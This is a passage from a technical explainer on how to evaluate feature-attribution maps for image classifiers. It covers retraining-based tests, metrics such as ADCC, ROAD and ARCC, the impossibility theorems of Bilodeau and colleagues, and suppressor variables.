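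One likely reason is that these two methods appeared to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a network can often fill in isolated gaps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) supports this. On CIFAR-10, removing up to 70% of the pixels, as ranked by Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation, did not lower accuracy, whereas Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, which produce smooth maps, did well. The paper's own method, InputIBA, did slightly worse than those two, but smoothing its maps brought it about level with them. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that Grad-CAM did well and Integrated Gradients poorly on CIFAR-10, despite the axioms that Integrated Gradients satisfies.

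The gaps may themselves reveal the class. If guided backpropagation ranks the outline of a bird highest, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped line that a new network can learn to recognise. Random gaps don't provide this clue, which could explain part of random removal's advantage.

ROAR also tests a different network from the one the map explains. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the result therefore reflects the important features of the dataset more than those of a particular model. This matters most for spurious cues. Suppose a network relies entirely on a hospital tag, and a faithful map highlights only the tag. A new network trained on images without the tag may learn to use the lungs and be just as accurate, in which case ROAR would give the faithful map a bad score.

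Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall when several features carry the same information, and suggest removing pixels in stages to detect this. They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label, and deliberately ranked the other 12 first. Deleting features in this order without retraining lowered accuracy quickly, which made the ranking look good, while ROAR showed no loss until all 12 were gone. But all 16 features shared a source of random noise, and the original model could use the 12 to subtract that noise from the informative four. Both results were therefore correct, because the original model depended on the 12 features but a retrained model could do without them.

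### Images with a known answer

Researchers can also build a dataset in which only certain pixels can help the network. Domeniconi and colleagues did this in 2026 with six classes of shape: filled and empty circles, squares and triangles. They gave the shapes random colours, sizes, angles and positions, and placed them on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class had the same mix of backgrounds, so the background could not help with classification. The networks reached about 99% accuracy on test images with new backgrounds, and the researchers took the shape's pixels as the correct map.

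Each map's score is its cosine similarity to the correct map. In an image of 100 pixels with a shape of four pixels, a map that marks exactly the shape scores 1, while a map that is equally bright everywhere scores 4/(10 × 2) = 0.2. The correct map is still an assumption, since a network might recognise a triangle from one corner and never use the rest. Even so, counting attribution to the background as an error is safer here than for a photograph.

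Domeniconi and colleagues used these scores to test the metrics that researchers apply to ordinary photographs. A common one, Average Drop, multiplies the image by the map, so that only the highlighted parts stay bright, and measures how far the class probability falls. A map that is 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect result. A composite metric called ADCC tries to prevent this by combining Average Drop (AD) with two other measures. Complexity (Cmx) is the average brightness of the map, which should be low. Coherency (Chn) is the correlation between the map and a second one that the same method computes from the masked image. ADCC is their harmonic mean:

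ADCC = 3 / [1/Chn + 1/(1 − Cmx) + 1/(1 − AD)]

HalfCAM, a map designed to fool ADCC, sets every pixel to 0.5 except for one 0 and one 1. Multiplying a photograph by this map just darkens it, so the network may still recognise the object and AD stays near 0. Cmx is 0.5. If the 0 and the 1 are always in the same places, Chn is 1. ADCC is then 3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75, although the map contains no information about the network. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, HalfCAM's average scores on AD and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods.

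ROAD, a deletion metric that Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, was not fooled. It removes pixels by blending them into their surroundings, which reduces the problem of unfamiliar images without retraining. It does this once with the most relevant pixels and once with the least relevant ones, and subtracts the resulting class probabilities:

ROAD = average over *k* of [*p*(least relevant *k* removed) − *p*(most relevant *k* removed)]

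Domeniconi and colleagues set *k* to 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels. If removing the least relevant pixels leaves a network's probability at 0.9 and removing the most relevant ones leaves it at 0.2, the difference is 0.7. HalfCAM ranks almost all pixels equally, so the two removals have similar effects and the score is close to 0.

But ROAD considers only the order of the pixels. Raising every value of a map to the power of 1/8 turns 0.01 into 0.56, so a nearly black background becomes bright, yet the order stays the same. In one example, this left ROAD at 0.71. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore proposed ARCC, the score they also used to evaluate RefineCAM, which replaces Average Drop with ROAD:

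ARCC = 3 / [1/Chn + 1/(1 − Cmx) + 1/ROAD]

ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63 for the brightened map. If HalfCAM's ROAD is 0.02, its ARCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 50) = 0.06.

The researchers then compared the metrics on maps from ten attribution methods and four networks. On their own dataset, ARCC scores had the highest correlation with how similar the maps were to the correct ones. They repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds from which a program can remove parts such as the beak to measure their importance. ARCC and ROAD did about equally well there. Average Drop had the lowest correlation on both datasets, which is good evidence against relying on it.

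The evidence that ARCC improves on ROAD is weaker, because it comes only from the researchers' own dataset. The correct maps in that dataset are all fairly small shapes, which favors a metric that rewards small maps. Rewarding small maps can be a mistake when a network relies on the background. Suppose a network uses only the sky, which fills 80% of a photograph, and a map marks exactly the sky with a value of 1. Even if ROAD and Coherency were both perfect, ARCC would be 3/(1 + 5 + 1) = 0.43, compared with 0.96 for an equally good map of an object that fills 10% of the image. A developer who used ARCC to choose between maps could therefore reject the one that shows the spurious cue.

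## What an attribution value does and does not imply

Even when the method is sound and the map is computed correctly, a single number per pixel may contain little information about how the network responds to small changes in the image. Suppose a hospital tag has an attribution of 1. That value may not show whether a bolder tag would raise the score or a slightly fainter one would lower it, because those changes produce images other than the one the map explains.

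### Four models with a single input

Let *x* be the contrast of the tag, where 0 means no tag, 1 is the contrast on this X-ray, and a bolder tag has a value above 1. To keep the example simple, suppose the score depends on nothing else. With a baseline of 0, completeness alone determines the attribution, because there is no other feature to share it with:

*A* = *f*(1) − *f*(0)

Integrated Gradients and SHAP therefore agree here. The table applies this formula to four models made of straight pieces.

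| Model | Attribution at *x* = 1 | Slope at *x* = 1 | Change in score if *x* rises to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ = min(2*x*, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *f*₂ = *x* | 1 | 1 | +0.1 |
| *f*₃ = min(4*x*, 3 − 2*x*) | 1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| *f*₄ = min(2*x*, 2 − 2*x*) | 0 | −2 | −0.2 |

The first three models give this X-ray the same score and the same attribution, but increasing the tag's contrast further has no effect in *f*₁, raises the score in *f*₂ and lowers it in *f*₃. In *f*₄, the score climbs to 1 at a contrast of 0.5 and then falls back to 0. The rise and fall cancel, so the tag gets no attribution even though the score is sensitive to its contrast. A small ReLU network can compute any of these functions. For example, *f*₃ equals 4·ReLU(*x*) − 6·ReLU(*x* − 0.5) for every contrast *x* ≥ 0.

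The attribution does correctly predict the effect of erasing the tag, which returns *x* to 0. The score falls by 1 in the first three models and stays the same in *f*₄. With several features, even this prediction can fail, as it did for min(*x*₁, *x*₂), where Integrated Gradients assigned zero attribution to an input that the output depended on.

### Inference as a hypothesis test

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this kind of example. It treats reading an attribution as a hypothesis test, in which the user uses the attributions to answer a yes-or-no question about the network, such as whether a slightly bolder tag would raise the score.

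Such a test has a sensitivity, the probability of answering "yes" when that is correct, and a specificity, the probability of answering "no" when that is correct. Both refer to the model on which the test does worst. Someone who ignores the attributions and says "yes" at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Random guessing always gives a total of 1, so a useful test needs a higher total.

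No test based on the attribution can achieve this for the four models. The correct answer is "yes" for *f*₂ and "no" for *f*₃, but the user sees an attribution of 1 in both cases. If she answers "yes" with probability *q* whenever she sees a 1, her sensitivity is at most *q* and her specificity at most 1 − *q*. It follows that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Bilodeau and colleagues proved this bound for models with many features and for every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. In a model that sums a separate function of each feature, Integrated Gradients and SHAP therefore give each feature the change in its own function, so the one-dimensional argument applies to each feature separately.

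The theorem rests on two assumptions. Roughly, the baseline must lie outside the range of inputs that the question is about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to include models that behave differently inside that range but have the same attributions because their behaviour outside it compensates. Both assumptions are necessary in the example. If the baseline were 0.9, all four models would be straight between the baseline and the input, and the attribution would reveal the slope. If the developer knew that the model was a straight line, an attribution of 1 with a baseline of 0 would mean that its slope was 1. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, neural networks easily satisfy the second assumption. They apply their result to finding spurious features and to recourse, which means working out how to change an input to get a different decision.

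### From worst cases to ordinary networks

The theorem rules out a guarantee that inferences from attributions are correct, but it doesn't show that they usually fail. If 90 of every 100 networks that produce an attribution of 1 behaved like *f*₂ and the other 10 like *f*₃, a user who always answered "yes" would be right 90% of the time. How often real networks resemble *f*₃ is an empirical question.

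Bilodeau and colleagues tested inferences from attribution values on eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used ten networks for each dataset and tested the inferences on 20 examples. On the image datasets, the results were close to random guessing for every attribution method they tried. The inferences can therefore fail for networks as well as for specially constructed functions.

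However, these tests treated single pixels as features and sampled ten of them per image. One pixel among thousands usually has a tiny effect, which small errors can hide, whereas a hospital tag or a patch of snow covers hundreds of pixels. Suppose each of 100 tag pixels adds 0.01 to the score, and each attribution has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A single attribution then has the right sign only 58% of the time. The sum over the tag averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it has the right sign 98% of the time. Real errors are probably not independent, which would reduce this advantage, but near-chance results for pixels are still weak evidence about regions.

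*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* extends the mathematical bound to groups of features, so adding up the attributions of a region doesn't restore the guarantee. Maps can still contain useful information in practice, since the second classifier that Cardozo and colleagues trained could use them to tell spurious networks from normal ones. This is compatible with the theorem because all of those networks came from two narrow groups trained on known data, so the classifier didn't have to allow for every function a network could compute.

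### What a gradient can establish

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the bound doesn't apply to it, and it does distinguish *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃. Local sensitivity is exactly what the question about a slightly bolder tag concerns. For a smooth function and a change of size *h*,

*f*(*x* + *h*) = *f*(*x*) + *h* · *f*′(*x*) + error, with |error| ≤ *K**h*²/2

where *K* is the greatest curvature between the two points. Suppose the slope is 2 and the curvature is at most 10. An increase of 0.1 then changes the score by 0.2, give or take 0.05, so the score must rise. For an increase of 0.5, the estimate is 1, give or take 1.25, and the score might fall. As *h* shrinks, the error shrinks faster than the estimate, so a gradient other than zero gives the right direction for small enough changes. In a ReLU network the prediction is exact until the change switches some unit on or off.

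Erasing a hospital tag isn't a small change in this sense, and because *f*₁ saturates, its gradient doesn't show the effect of erasing the tag. The developer would also need to know *K*, which a gradient map doesn't include, to tell how far she can trust the gradient.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, make this dependence on prior knowledge precise. They start with the set of all functions that the model might be, given what the user already knows, and keep those that agree with the model's prediction for the input. An explanation is informative if the functions that also share the model's explanation form a less complex set. They measure complexity by how well the functions *g* in a set *G* can match random labels at *n* points:

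Rad(*G*) = average over σ of max_g (1/*n*) Σᵢ σᵢ*g*(*x*ᵢ), with each σᵢ equal to +1 or −1 at random

Suppose the user knows only that the function is differentiable and stays between −1 and 1. Such functions can match any labels at other points, so the complexity is 1. Learning the gradient at one input rules out every function with a different gradient there, but the remaining functions can still match any labels elsewhere. The complexity remains 1, so the gradient isn't informative. If the user instead knows that the function is a straight line in one variable, the prediction and the gradient leave only one possible function, so the complexity is 0.

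Günther and colleagues proved that gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP is uninformative when it could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative if the function's gradients and curvature are known to be small, and SHAP becomes informative for trees with few levels. A developer can also add information to the explanation by attesting that it holds for a whole neighbourhood of the input. Günther and colleagues doubt that explanations of this type could satisfy Article 86 of the EU AI Act without such additions.

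These results concern tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave images to future work. Their criterion is also strict, since an explanation passes only if it simplifies the whole set of possible functions. A gradient can fail this test and still be exactly right about the effect of a very small change in the input, which may be all a particular user wants to know.

### Stable explanations and ways to change a decision

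Requiring attribution maps to change smoothly with the image can conflict with using them to tell people how to get a different decision. The requirement seems reasonable because maps that jump after a tiny change to the image are easy to manipulate. But *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that for some continuous models, no single attribution method can both change smoothly and provide this guidance.

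An attribution method is robust if its output changes continuously with the input. It is recourse sensitive if, whenever some permitted change would achieve the user's goal, the attribution points towards such a change. Recourse sensitivity depends only on the attribution's direction, not its length.

One of their examples is *f*(*x*) = *x*². Suppose the user wants to raise the output by at least 0.5 and can change *x* by at most 1. Moving right is enough if *x* is at least −0.25, because (*x* + 1)² − *x*² = 2*x* + 1. By symmetry, moving left is enough if *x* is at most 0.25. At *x* = −0.5 only moving left works, so the attribution must be negative, and at *x* = 0.5 it must be positive. A continuous attribution must pass through 0 somewhere between −0.25 and 0.25. At that point it gives the user no direction, although either direction would work. SmoothGrad, for instance, gives an attribution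 of 2*x*, which is 0 at *x* = 0. A counterfactual explanation avoids this by always giving a direction, but it is then discontinuous where the direction changes.

The same thing can happen with photographs. Fokkema and colleagues describe a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person stands out from the background. If *b* is the average brightness of the background and *p* that of the person, the score is

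*f* = (*b* − *p*)²

Suppose a picture needs a score of 0.04 to be accepted, and the person and background both have an average brightness of 0.5. The score and its gradient at every pixel are 0, but darkening the background to 0.3 or brightening it to 0.7 would be enough. For one of the rejected pictures tested, the maps from LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were all flat. A user who followed any of these maps would either change nothing or change the brightness of the person and background equally, and the score would stay the same.

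The theorem doesn't apply when the set of accepted inputs is convex, which means that the straight line between any two accepted inputs stays inside the set. An arrow to the nearest accepted input is then both robust and recourse sensitive, but only very simple classifiers meet this condition. Fokkema and colleagues suggest showing users several options instead of one, such as both darkening and brightening the background. When a method can't have both properties, they would give up robustness, because someone who asks for recourse mainly needs a change that works.

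### Features that matter without predicting the label

A region isn't necessarily a spurious cue just because the score depends on it. A network can use a feature that isn't associated with the label to correct another feature that is. Statisticians call the first feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization*, by Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), argues that common attribution methods systematically assign importance to suppressor variables and that people misread the result.

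A variation on one of their examples uses an X-ray. Let *D* be the signal of disease and *E* the exposure, which varies between images for reasons unrelated to disease. The brightness of the lung is *D* + *E*, and the brightness of an empty corner is *E*. A network that subtracts the corner from the lung gets

(*D* + *E*) − *E* = *D*

If *D* = 2 and *E* = 3, the lung has a brightness of 5, the corner has 3, and the score is 2. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns 5 to the lung and −3 to the corner. The corner by itself contains no information about the diagnosis, though a viewer who sees it highlighted might suspect a hospital tag.

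An intervention can mislead in the same way. If an auditor blacks out the corner, the score rises from 2 to 5, which confirms that the network uses the corner. But if she increases the exposure of the whole X-ray from 3 to 4, the score stays at 2. The network uses the corner to cancel out the effect of exposure, so a repair that made it ignore the corner would make its diagnoses worse. The auditor can tell a suppressor from a spurious cue by checking whether the corner's brightness predicts the diagnosis on its own.

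Haufe and colleagues list the gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations among the methods with this problem, and name lighting and weather as possible suppressors in photographs. It's debatable whether this is a fault of the methods. The value of −3 describes the computation correctly, and a method that set it to 0 would hide a step the network performs. But it's a mistake to treat the value as evidence about how the corner relates to the disease, because determining that requires information about the data as well as the network.

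An attribution map of one network isn't a reliable guide to which features matter for the task in general. *Signal or noise?* compared networks trained to classify electrocardiograms, using the same data but different random seeds. All performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The networks had presumably learned different functions that give similar answers on the test data, so each map could be correct for its own network.

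### Querying the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that a user with a precise question run the network on altered inputs and observe the output. To find out whether a bolder tag would raise the score, the developer can make the tag bolder. Comparing *f*(1) with *f*(1.1) takes two queries and distinguishes the first three models, which the complete attribution could not do. Occlusion is another such query.

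Questions about a range of inputs take more queries. Suppose the developer wants to know whether any contrast between 0 and 2 would reverse the diagnosis, and tries *n* contrasts at random. If a share *r* of the range reverses it, the probability that she misses all of these contrasts is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

If an effect occupies a share *r* = 0.1 of the range, 29 queries are enough to find it with a probability of 95%. If *r* = 0.001, the user needs about 3,000. Direct querying is therefore reliable only for effects that occupy a reasonably large part of the range, but the user can calculate the risk of missing an effect.

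The number of queries needed rises steeply when several pixels have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated, without running an experiment, that testing for reliance on a ten-pixel watermark would take roughly 20,000 queries. Such a number could arise if, for example, a random query had a 40% chance of giving any one pixel a suitable value. It would then get all ten right with a probability of 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500, so 20,000 queries would have an 88% chance of at least one success. For 20 pixels, the same chance would require about 190 million queries.

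All of this assumes that the developer knows where the watermark is. If she doesn't, she can't test every possibility, because a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains more than 10⁴⁰ different sets of ten pixels. If she knows both where the watermark is and what it looks like, she can avoid most of the testing by pasting it into images and comparing the output before and after. Doing this for 300 images takes 600 queries. If the label never changes, she can be 95% confident that the watermark changes it in no more than about 1% of similar images. But she learns nothing about cues she didn't think to paste in.
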